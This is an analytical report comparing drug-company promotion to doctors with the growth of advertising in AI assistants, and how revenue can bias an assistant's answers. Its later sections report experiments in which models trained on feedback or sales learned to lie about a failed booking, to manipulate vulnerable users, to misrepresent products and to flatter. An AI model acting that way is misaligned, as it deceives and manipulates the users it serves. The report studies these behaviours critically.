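The confidence interval for the total is 1,320 to 2,400. The average doctor would write fewer than two extra prescriptions a year. With drug A, the same visits would produce nearly 19 per doctor. The calculation assumes that the twelfth visit works as well as the first. Several studies found diminishing returns from repeated visits, so it probably overstates the effect.

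Estimates vary widely. The estimate from another study in Spurling and colleagues' review is that 1.8 visits led to five new prescriptions, about 18 times the rate for drug C. The difference could reflect the drug's merits, the competition, the doctor's existing habits or the researchers' methods.

The most striking increases come from Orlowski and Wateska (1992), who studied resort trips, which are much more lavish than sales visits. Two companies' drugs, an antibiotic and a heart drug, were new to a large American hospital. For each drug, ten doctors went with a partner on an all-expenses-paid trip to an attractive resort, where they attended a symposium about it. Average use of the antibiotic rose from 81 prescriptions before the trip to 272 afterwards, and of the heart drug from 34 to 87. Some of this growth might have happened without the trips, since new drugs often catch on anyway.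 The study covered only 20 doctors at one hospital, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect, and even weaker evidence about what a representative achieves by bringing a doctor lunch.

### What doctors make of the visits

Any doctor would find it hard to notice that she was writing two extra prescriptions a year. She is more likely to remember whether the visit was useful, and doctors often think it was.

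*Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin* records doctors' opinions of sales visits soon after they took place. In the mid-1990s the US regulator had approved gabapentin only as an add-on treatment for certain epileptic seizures. A market research company was paying doctors to fill in a short form after each sales visit, and 116 forms about gabapentin emerged in a whistleblower's lawsuit over the drug's marketing. Two thirds of the visits lasted five minutes or less. Doctors rated 65% of the visits highly for informational value. After 46% of the visits, they planned to prescribe or recommend gabapentin more, and they never planned to use it less.

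In 38% of the visits, the main message included a use that the regulator hadn't approved. Doctors were about as likely to plan to prescribe more gabapentin after hearing about unapproved uses as after hearing only about the approved one. A high rating for information didn't reliably predict a planned increase. Increases were most likely among doctors who had prescribed gabapentin little or not at all, and among those who had met the representative in a small group. The forms recorded these plans, not actual prescriptions, and there was no comparison group, so we can't determine from them how many prescriptions followed. They suggest that a doctor's sense of having learned something is a poor guide to whether the visit influenced her or was based on good evidence.

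Doctors also tend to think that drug companies influence other doctors more than themselves. In 1999, Michael Steinman and others surveyed 105 trainee doctors in the United States about gifts and contact with representatives, in a study that Fickweiler and colleagues summarise. Of these trainees, 61% believed that their own prescribing was unaffected, but only 16% thought the same of other doctors. German medical students showed the same tendency: 25% expected gifts to influence their own future prescribing, and 45% expected gifts to influence their classmates'.

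Among Canadian psychiatry trainees in the same review, those who had received the most money and promotional items were the most likely to believe that talking to representatives didn't affect them. Gifts may make people complacent, or people who feel immune may see no reason to refuse them. A survey can't show which explanation is right. In *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians*, Salmasi, Ming and Khan (2016) reviewed 15 studies from nine countries and found that most doctors believed representatives wouldn't influence their prescribing. Many of these doctors knew that the information from representatives was somewhat biased, but met them anyway because it was convenient. One family doctor said she could surely find the same information elsewhere but doubted she would have time to read it.

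Some doctors do recognize that they are influenced. In a Jordanian survey, 73% of doctors agreed that drug promotion influences their practice, and in an Indian survey, 62% said the same about drug company representatives. These doctors may have been franker than others, or the influence on them may have been stronger and easier to see. Either way, they may not know which of their prescriptions it changed.

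### Do patients gain anything?

A representative can help patients by getting doctors to use a good drug they have been slow to adopt, so more prescribing isn't necessarily worse. Spurling and colleagues found little evidence of this benefit but couldn't rule it out, because none of the 58 studies they reviewed followed patients' health. Nor did any of the 19 studies in Brax and colleagues' review.

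A small study by Spingarn, Berlin and Strom (1996) found that trainee doctors who attended a drug company talk made better treatment choices in one case and worse choices in another. The talk, at an American hospital, was about Lyme disease, and the speaker was an academic who was also a drug company executive. Researchers later asked 75 trainees how they would treat several cases. Those who had attended were far more likely to choose the company's drug for a patient whose heart was affected by the disease, which was the right choice. Mild Lyme disease called for an oral antibiotic, but none of the 22 attendees chose an appropriate one, compared with 21% of the 53 trainees who hadn't attended. The talk apparently taught attendees to use the company's drug, and they used it even when it was inappropriate.

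Gabapentin has a similarly mixed history. Trials later found that it worked for nerve pain and for preventing migraine, two of the unapproved uses that sales representatives promoted. But for almost the whole period when they were promoting those uses, nobody had published the trials. Other uses they promoted never gained good support.

Economic theory offers a more general argument for promotion. A company with few competitors charges a high price, which keeps some patients from getting a drug that would help them. Promotion can counter this by increasing prescriptions. In the model in *No Free Lunch?*, high prices held prescribing of the heart drugs below the best level, and payments to doctors moved it back towards that level. But patients and insurers still have to pay the high price for each extra prescription, so they aren't necessarily better off.

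Other evidence is less favourable. Most research on payments has looked at doctors switching between equivalent drugs, according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, a 2023 study by Mitchell and colleagues. Such a switch may only cost the patient money. The study itself looked at cancer treatments that guidelines advise against or that offer poor value. Carey and colleagues summarise it as showing that marketing makes cancer care follow guidelines less closely.

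Carey and colleagues tested whether patients lived longer. After a doctor's first payment for any cancer drug, her total spending on cancer drugs rose by 8.9% and the number of patients she treated with them rose by 6.3%. The share of her patients who died within a year didn't detectably change. The new patients were healthier than her earlier ones, which alone should have reduced deaths. When Carey and colleagues adjusted for this, deaths appeared to rise slightly, though the increase could easily be due to chance.

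They go further and argue that their results rule out the survival benefits seen in trials of new cancer drugs. This is less convincing. About two thirds of the payments concerned immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack a tumour. From trial results, Carey and colleagues calculate that one-year mortality should have fallen by 2.05 percentage points, and their data exclude any fall larger than 0.74. But the 2.05 figure would apply only if the payment had changed treatment for all of a doctor's cancer patients, when her spending rose by just 8.9%. Scaling the benefit down in proportion gives a much smaller number:

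2.05 × 0.089 = 0.18 percentage points

The main analysis cannot rule out a fall of 0.18 points. Even the analysis that allows for healthier patients rules out only falls larger than about 0.20. The study also followed deaths for two years at most, and some patients with slow-growing cancers might benefit later.

The study's evidence about money is firmer. Carey and colleagues calculated the cost of each extra year of healthy life in the best case for the drug companies, the largest reduction in deaths that their data allowed. Each year would have cost about $37,000 in the main analysis and about $140,000 after allowing for healthier patients, against a common American cost-effectiveness threshold of $100,000. On the study's central estimates, the extra spending did not improve survival.

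## How have AI companies begun to earn money from their assistants' advice?

Since early 2026, sellers have been able to pay to reach ChatGPT's users while they decide what to buy, much as drug companies pay to reach doctors who are about to choose a drug. AI companies mostly sell this access as labelled ads next to the assistant's answer. They have also tried taking commissions on purchases, and a small market has begun for ads that software reads before any person does. Very few people have investigated whether advertisers' payments have changed what ChatGPT or its major rivals recommend, and nobody has publicly shown that they have.

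### OpenAI's change of mind

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads "a last resort for us as a business model". *Ads in Chats* (Marschall, 2026) lists the remark alongside other technology executives' professed dislike of advertising. In the same appearance, at Harvard Business School, Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Primer's *ChatGPT ads for marketing*. Late that year, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was thinking about advertising but had "no active plans".

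On 2 December 2025 Altman issued an internal "code red" that paused all work on ads, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. But on 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads, and it began the test in the United States on 9 February.

*Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of ads for logged-in adults on the free plan or Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. More expensive plans had no ads. The ads appeared in a labelled box, separate from the answer, and OpenAI promised that they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user had responded to before, so someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, and didn't show them to users it believed were under 18.

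The first advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand views, so the minimum covered about 3.3 million views. By May, American advertisers of any size could buy ads themselves, and the ads also reached people who hadn't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

| Date in 2026 | Advertising revenue, as a yearly rate | Where advertisers could buy |
|---|---|---|
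| 9 February | launch | United States |
| 26 March | over $100 million | United States, with Canada, Australia and New Zealand to follow |
| 31 August | $1 billion | more than 40 countries |
| 21 October | not given | 89 countries |
| November, before the holiday sales | $2 billion | not given |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | not given |

The August figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and the October figures from its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI announced in October that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* treats this as the number now using the platform, up from 20,000 in late August. But OpenAI's wording covers everyone who had advertised since February, including those who tried it once and left, so the number of active advertisers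 may have grown much less than these figures suggest.

Friar gave the two latest revenue figures at an industry event. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports them with the warning that a yearly rate assumes recent revenue will continue for twelve months. Three billion dollars a year is about $8.2 million a day, and OpenAI reached that pace around one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Its actual advertising revenue for 2026 will be far lower than $3 billion, since the yearly rate didn't reach $1 billion until late August.

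Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal target, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Ads made up 4% of that total at their pre-holiday rate and 6% at their later rate. OpenAI also expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, fifteen times its annual ad revenue at the later rate.

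Those finances have affected what OpenAI asks of its staff. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told them that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) cites a memo that Bloomberg obtained. Brockman described weekly users as a "proxy metric" and asked staff to plan six months ahead instead of two years. In August OpenAI had used "North Star" to describe protecting people's trust in ChatGPT.

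The August statement was about the advertising business and the December one was about the whole company, so OpenAI could hold to both. But the two can conflict. Losing users' trust costs an operator money mainly in the long run, and a company that plans only six months ahead has less reason to care about customers it might lose in two years.

### What an advertiser buys

OpenAI sells its ads through an auction that takes account of relevance, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). In the usual version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score and the highest result wins. Suppose someone asks for help with a trip to Lisbon. A luggage maker bids $4 a click and scores 0.5 for relevance, while a hotel bids $3 and scores 0.8:

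luggage maker: $4 × 0.5 = 2.0

hotel: $3 × 0.8 = 2.4

The hotel wins and, because this is a second-price auction, pays only enough to match the runner-up, which here is 2.0 / 0.8, or $2.50 a click. The weighting keeps a rich advertiser from appearing in every conversation just by outbidding the others. But relevance here means that the ad fits what the user is asking about, so a bad hotel can still score well.

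At launch, advertisers paid for views. By late August, advertisers in most campaigns either paid per click or had the system adjust their bids to get a result such as a purchase. Many advertisers measured results with the Pixel, code on their own websites that reports what visitors do there.

Drug companies had to buy prescription records to find out whether a sales visit had worked. OpenAI's advertising platform gives advertisers similar information about their ads, but only as totals, so they can't track one person the way a sales representative could track one doctor. OpenAI has more information than the advertisers because it holds the conversations and also receives the advertisers' reports of what people bought.

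OpenAI has highlighted one online shop that it says earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. But several days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion rate, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads weren't performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). An OpenAI marketing executive said that 20% of weekly users have "commercial intent", according to eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. With a billion weekly users, that would be 200 million people. If ads in a box under the answer don't produce enough sales to them, advertisers will want a format that does. OpenAI has said that it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users inside ChatGPT, but hasn't explained what that would involve.

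### Google and the others

Google has extended its large advertising business to AI search. By December 2025, it had expanded ads on its AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews, to eleven more countries, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. The ads run above or below the summary and, in some markets, within it. Google has also tested ads in AI Mode, a more conversational form of search.

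Google has been more careful with its chatbot, Gemini. On 14 January 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads there, according to Goldman (2026) in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. By early December, its AI division, Google DeepMind, was looking for an engineering director to build them. The job listing, which Dosi (2026) covered on 5 December in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, described using several messages in a chat to work out which ads suit the user. Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google then made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising work. This is good evidence that Google intends to put ads in Gemini, though companies do drop projects they have hired for.

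Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with ads in 2024, well before OpenAI. Microsoft added them to its Copilot assistant a few months later, and by January 2026 Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had them too, according to *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Perplexity then backed out of advertising, and its executives told the Financial Times in February 2026 that ads could make users doubt its answers.

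Meta says it may use what people tell its AI to choose the ads they see elsewhere on its platforms, so it can earn money from a conversation that contains no ads. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. In August 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Of all these schemes, his comes closest to selling the advice itself, but he was describing a plan, which is weaker evidence than a working product.

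### Commissions and agents that buy

OpenAI tried taking commissions in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from some online sellers without leaving ChatGPT. The seller paid a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee had no effect on which products ChatGPT showed. It also said that offering Instant Checkout was one factor in how ChatGPT ranked sellers of the same product.

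OpenAI gave convenience as the reason, and a buyer may well prefer a merchant with a quicker checkout, but those merchants also paid OpenAI. The user loses little if every seller charges the same price, and more if a slightly cheaper seller ranks lower because it hasn't joined the scheme. When the ad test began in early 2026, *ChatGPT Shows Ads* listed "ecommerce" in OpenAI's revenue strategy, alongside advertising, subscriptions and fees from software developers. But in March OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout and let merchants use their own checkouts.

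Commercial incentives matter more when an agent buys things for a user, because the user may never see the alternatives. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web and make purchases through accounts the user has connected. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Because subscribers pay for Dots, OpenAI doesn't need a share of what they buy. If it did take one, sellers would be paying it to choose for buyers. Google may face the same temptation, since it plans to bring agents to its search engine and then make money from them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

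### Ads for software to read

Some ads now reach users through the tools their AI assistants use. Many AI agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. An agent looking for headphones might send a request to a shopping tool. The server that runs the tool returns a list of products, which may include a paid listing or a link that earns the server's owner a commission. The user sees only the answer the model writes from that list, so a "sponsored" label reaches the user only if the model includes it.

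Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how common this is. In November 2026 they contacted 332,130 public addresses for such servers, and 101,363 replied with a list of their tools. The team sent test queries to tools that only look things up, and used language models to check the responses for ads. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that replied, and 226 of these returned ads.

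The trade is therefore tiny, though these numbers undercount it because nearly 160,000 of the addresses required a login and the researchers couldn't see what those servers return. They also identified 173 advertising networks that sell to agents or chat apps, but only ten servers mentioned any of them. On about half of the servers with ads, the owners had inserted the ads themselves.

Most of these owners earned commission on links. This doesn't necessarily distort the results, because an owner can attach a commission to a product that would have appeared anyway. Paid placements, which can change what the agent receives and in what order, appeared on only nine servers.

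Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for five kinds of disclosure, including the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad, and 42.2% of the ads had none of them. About 65% of the links hid where they led. Many tools changed their ads when a query showed an intention to buy, but did so without disclosing more. A tool's owner has a reason to leave labels off, because in earlier experiments that the study cites, agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored".

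Pouryousef and colleagues didn't track what happened after the server responded, so they don't know how often a real assistant passed one of these ads on to a user, or whether it kept the label if the ad had one.

### Does advertising pay for free access?

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they let more people use good AI. Running the free and Go plans takes expensive computing, which ads help pay for. People who dislike ads can buy a more expensive plan, or stay on the free plan without ads and accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI made the same case in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), when it brought ads to 31 European countries, and added that ads can help people find products they would like.

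The first part of this argument is strong. In October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, of whom a reported 35 million, or about 4%, subscribed to the Plus or Pro plans. Most of the others can't or won't pay $20 a month, and some would lose access if OpenAI had to charge everyone.

But ads don't yet pay for much. At the post-holiday rate of $3 billion a year, they bring in $2.50 for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure is higher for people who see ads, since some users have ad-free plans or live where there are no ads. Go subscribers pay $96 a year and still see ads, so the ads don't support only free access. *Artificial Influence* (Burch, 2026) puts OpenAI's projected infrastructure costs at $1.4 trillion over the next decade. Ads would have to earn far more from each user to cover a serious share of that, which worries the critics.

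Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the ad test began and explained why in a New York Times essay. She objected to ads that would draw on what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. People had shared these things partly because they thought ChatGPT had no other agenda, and she warned that ads built on them could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She didn't think advertising itself was immoral, and she agreed that AI is expensive to run. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but compared the company to Facebook, which didn't keep its early promises about privacy when it came under pressure to earn more.

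Hitzig accepts OpenAI's point about free access, so it doesn't refute her argument. An operator could fund a free plan with ads matched only to the current question. In some places, OpenAI also matches ads to past chats by default, subject to the user's settings. The case for free access doesn't explain why OpenAI must do this. It probably does so because better-targeted ads earn more.

CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, objects more broadly that advertisers become a second set of customers with much more money, and that the developer gradually moves from designing the product for its users to influencing those users for the advertisers' benefit. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* predicts that the labelled boxes will be replaced by ads that people can't recognise. Before their own company relied on advertising, Google's founders,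 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, similarly expected ad-funded search engines to favour advertisers over the people searching.

These are forecasts, but OpenAI's record so far supports part of them. Within ten months, the company expanded its ads from a limited American test to 89 countries and from logged-in users to anyone, and it moved from charging for views to pursuing sales. Throughout, it kept promising that ads don't influence answers.

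### Has payment changed an answer?

OpenAI's promise has had one outside check, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) by Emma Lurie and others, which is the only audit of ads in a working chatbot that Pouryousef and colleagues know of. The audit found that ChatGPT showed its ads below the response, separate from the text. Checking the layout wouldn't reveal whether the answers themselves favoured an advertiser.

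Other evidence is indirect. As of May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* had identified no working product that disclosed an open auction for space inside the generated answer, though a company could make such deals privately. According to Schneier on Security, many ChatGPT users believe they have seen paid placements in its responses, but a user who gets a recommendation for a well-known brand can't tell whether anyone paid for it. Experiments like the one with the sponsored flights show that models will favour a sponsor when the operator instructs them to, but not that any operator has given such instructions to real users' assistants.

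Researchers could run a better test because OpenAI opened ads to different countries on different dates, and each advertiser's campaigns had a specific start date. They could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every week, in countries with and without ads, and count how often it recommends each brand. If a brand's share of recommendations rose after it started advertising, and only where its ads were running, payment would be the likely cause. Researchers used this method to measure how drug-company lunches affect doctors' prescribing. It would cost less here because they can ask ChatGPT the same question a thousand times.

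## How can the pursuit of revenue change what an assistant says?

Revenue can affect an assistant's answers through the operator's instructions, the text the model reads and the scores used to train it. A company can also cause this unintentionally by testing two versions of an assistant and keeping the one that earns more. Nobody has publicly caught a major assistant favouring an advertiser in any of these ways, but experiments and live products show that several of these methods work.

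### What the operator tells the model and what the model reads

The quickest way to change what an assistant says is to add a line to its system prompt, such as an instruction to put certain airlines first. This costs almost nothing and can reach every user at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company quickly made ChatGPT less flattering in April 2025. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began replacing the model the next day, which took about 24 hours. An operator could add a commercial instruction just as fast, and remove it before anyone outside the company had tested the assistant.

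An operator can also leave its instructions alone and change what the model reads. An assistant with search scores stored passages for their relevance to the question and gives the best few to the model. Suppose someone asks about mattresses, the model will read two passages, and a manufacturer has paid for a bonus:

| Passage | Relevance | Paid bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
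| Consumer guide | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Manufacturer's page | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The model would normally read the test and the guide, but the ranking bonus replaces the guide with the manufacturer's page, so the model never sees what the guide recommended. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes this design and points out that the user would take the result for an ordinary answer. Outside auditors could detect the bonus from the ranking scores, but they usually can't get access to those scores.

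Sellers can achieve something similar without paying the operator by rewriting their own web pages, so even an assistant that carries no ads is exposed. In experiments the same paper collects, adding quotations, citations and statistics made a source up to 40% more visible in model-written answers. Manipulated web pages made a camera 2.5 times as likely to appear among Bing's recommendations.

When an agent books or buys things, which tool it uses can matter more than which passages it draws on. If it searches Expedia and not Booking.com, it won't find a hotel listed only on Booking.com. A search engine that favours a partner still shows the rival further down the page. An agent's memory can also carry a preference for a brand into later conversations without the advertiser paying again.

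Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose selling advertisers influence over a model's internal units, or neurons. They give the model sentences with a brand's name missing and identify the neurons that contribute most to it filling in that name rather than a competitor's. Advertisers bid for these neurons, and the system amplifies them while the model writes an answer. The more neurons an advertiser wins, the more strongly the model recommends its brand. Reading the system prompt or the retrieved passages would not reveal this influence.

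Yun and colleagues propose a system that sets prices to maximise revenue plus a weighted estimate of the answer's quality. The operator chooses the weight, which partly determines how far an advertiser can spoil an answer. The system is a research design, and they used a language model to estimate both clicks and quality, so they haven't shown how real users would respond.

### From naming a product to changing what people want

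Payment can affect more than which brand an answer names. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* divides commercial influence into four tiers, each harder to detect than the one before:

| Tier | What the payment changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertising | The product the answer names | A paid brand appears in a list of recommendations |
| Content framing | The kind of product or story the answer emphasises | A treadmill maker pays for the advice to invest in a good treadmill |
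| Behavioural redirection | What the user does next | The assistant suggests a paid link or follow-up question |
| Preference shaping | What the user comes to want | The assistant favours the same brand over many conversations |

The treadmill advice is an example of category steering, which promotes a whole type of product. A related form of content framing is problem amplification. For example, someone asks why they feel tired, and because supplement makers have paid, the answer dwells on vitamin deficiencies rather than changes to the person's habits. The answer names no product, so an operator wouldn't normally label any of it as an ad.

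A company can gain from this even if the assistant treats its brand no differently. Suppose that 20% of answers about tiredness recommend a supplement, and half of those lead the user to one dominant brand:

before payment: 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of users reach the brand

after payment: 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of users reach the brand

If the share of users who buy supplements rose from 20% to 60%, a brand with only 5% of those buyers would go from 1% of users to 3%. Dominant companies and trade associations therefore have the most reason to buy influence that expands a whole market. When drug companies make doctors aware of untreated conditions, that can be a real service or problem amplification, depending on whether the patient has the condition and would benefit from the drug.

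The paper defines commercial influence as the difference between what the model produces with the payment and what it would have produced without it. An auditor can start checking for a paid brand mention by looking for the name, but checking for paid framing requires the unpaid answer for comparison, because a model may emphasise vitamins for reasons unrelated to money. As of May 2026, most evidence for the three harder tiers came from demonstrations, though Perplexity had sold sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly phased out.

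### When sales count in the score

As an illustration, suppose an operator trains its model to maximise this score:

score = quality + w × sales rate

The weight w sets how much sales count. A user asks whether to replace an old laptop. One answer explains how to tell whether the old laptop is still good enough. It has a quality of 0.80, and 5% of users who read it buy something. The other answer warmly recommends a new laptop. Its quality is slightly lower, at 0.77, but 20% of users who read it buy something.

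| w | Score of the careful answer | Score of the selling answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| 0.1 | 0.805 | 0.790 |
| 0.2 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 0.3 | 0.815 | 0.830 |

The selling answer wins once w exceeds 0.2, which is the gap in quality (0.03) divided by the gap in sales (0.15). If the quality gap were only 0.003, with the same gap in sales, a weight just above 0.02 would be enough. A small commercial weight therefore mostly changes close calls, where a user or an auditor would find it hardest to say that the answer was wrong.

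Some companies already train models to sell. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent for the websites of shops and travel companies. Its developers compared replies that sellers had given at similar points in real conversations. They trained the model to prefer replies that came before a purchase, a booking or other progress over those that came before the customer stalled or left.

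Tannenbaum then randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to conditions that included no agent, a leading general-purpose model, and Javo. Both models had the same system prompt, catalogue and tools. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than the general-purpose model's. The advantage came from the training, so reading the prompt would not have revealed it. This is the vendor's own trial, and the agent openly worked for the shop.

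*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Fliggy, Alibaba's travel business, trained for persuasive price negotiation. In a test on 9,653 real conversations, the model's task completion rate was 5.94 percentage points higher than that of an older dialogue system. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this training from the benefit of using a language model at all.

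OpenAI has much of the data such a score would need. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets the conversation, runs the auction and serves the ads. OpenAI has also expanded its tools for measuring what ads achieve (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, OpenAI, 2026). Its promise about ads and answers would rule out including advertisers' sales in the score, but the company could change that policy and would need little new data to do so.

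### Persuasion that nobody ordered

An assistant can learn to manipulate users even if its operator never asks it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

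In another test, some simulated users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and filtering out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation. We can't infer from the experiment how common this is in products, because the model is old and the users were simulated, but it does show that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few.

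Training on real users creates similar pressure. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work by Han and others, who trained a model to predict positive reactions in a live product. They reported a gain with real users but also pressure to game the score, which they had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

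*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested sales more directly. Two small models wrote competing pitches for electronics, simulated customers chose between them, and training reinforced the winning pitches. After one version of this training, the Llama model's pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, again 56%. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, although the model was instructed to stay truthful. One pitch praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description didn't mention silicone.

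El and Zou summarise their sales results as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%. The other raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14%. A second model, Qwen, had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales hardly improved.

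False claims also can't explain most of Llama's success. The extra misrepresentations appeared in only 0.32% of its pitches. Even if each had won a contest that the model would otherwise have lost, they would account for about 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Unless the check missed many of them, most of the gain came from pitches that were more persuasive without being false, and a law against deceptive advertising would do little about those.

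*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes a model that haggled over prices and was trained on its own profit. It got better deals and became less honest. Five models without this training were already misleading about the prices they would accept, but misleading others didn't get them better deals. When a buyer and a seller trained together, the seller gained at the buyer's expense, and their combined earnings fell.

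Careful developers may be able to prevent outright falsehoods. Javo's training included 34,000 examples that taught it rules, such as making only claims found in the shop's catalogue, and a filter checked prices and policies before customers saw them. Tannenbaum reports that returns, complaints and unsupported claims stayed within limits set in advance. But these measures can't detect the loss to a customer who is satisfied with a purchase and never learns that a cheaper product would have been good enough.

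Sycophancy has sources other than training on approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those that score highest. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests, and found that preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there once the models had learned from example conversations.

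The two findings are compatible because the proof applies only when its condition holds. Yang and colleagues studied models with published training recipes, so their results don't show what happens when a company adds ratings from its own customers. But the results suggest that removing ratings from the score won't remove sycophancy. Commercial preferences could also affect which example conversations developers choose.

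### Keeping the version that does better

Companies often decide whether to release a new version of an assistant by running an A/B test, in which they give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. In April 2025, OpenAI approved a worse version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly because of the results of such a test. For this version, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

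An update to OpenAI's GPT‑4o did well in standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users responded positively. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people a week used ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

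ChatGPT carried no ads then, so this is evidence about the pursuit of approval, not of sales. It also shows that a company can correct a problem quickly when users can see it. Users recognise excessive praise, but a slight preference for one brand of luggage would probably have caused no outcry.

Meta has published a much longer series of such tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To choose answers for training, the company used signals such as whether the user was likely to reply within ten minutes. Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement in week-long tests, one by 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged.

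The one failure came from trusting a predicted score too much. A model trained to predict preferences scored the new version above the old one in 70.7% of cases on user conversations, but active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta then set a limit of 65% on such predicted wins. Its method also made the characters better at following instructions, which they did 84.8% of the time, up from 59.2%. People use these characters for entertainment and company, so they may want a longer chat, whereas someone who asks an assistant which washing machine to buy usually wants a short one.

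Small losses of quality can add up over many releases. As an illustration, suppose that each of 20 releases earns a little more than the last and gives up 0.3% of the assistant's quality:

0.997²⁰ = 0.942

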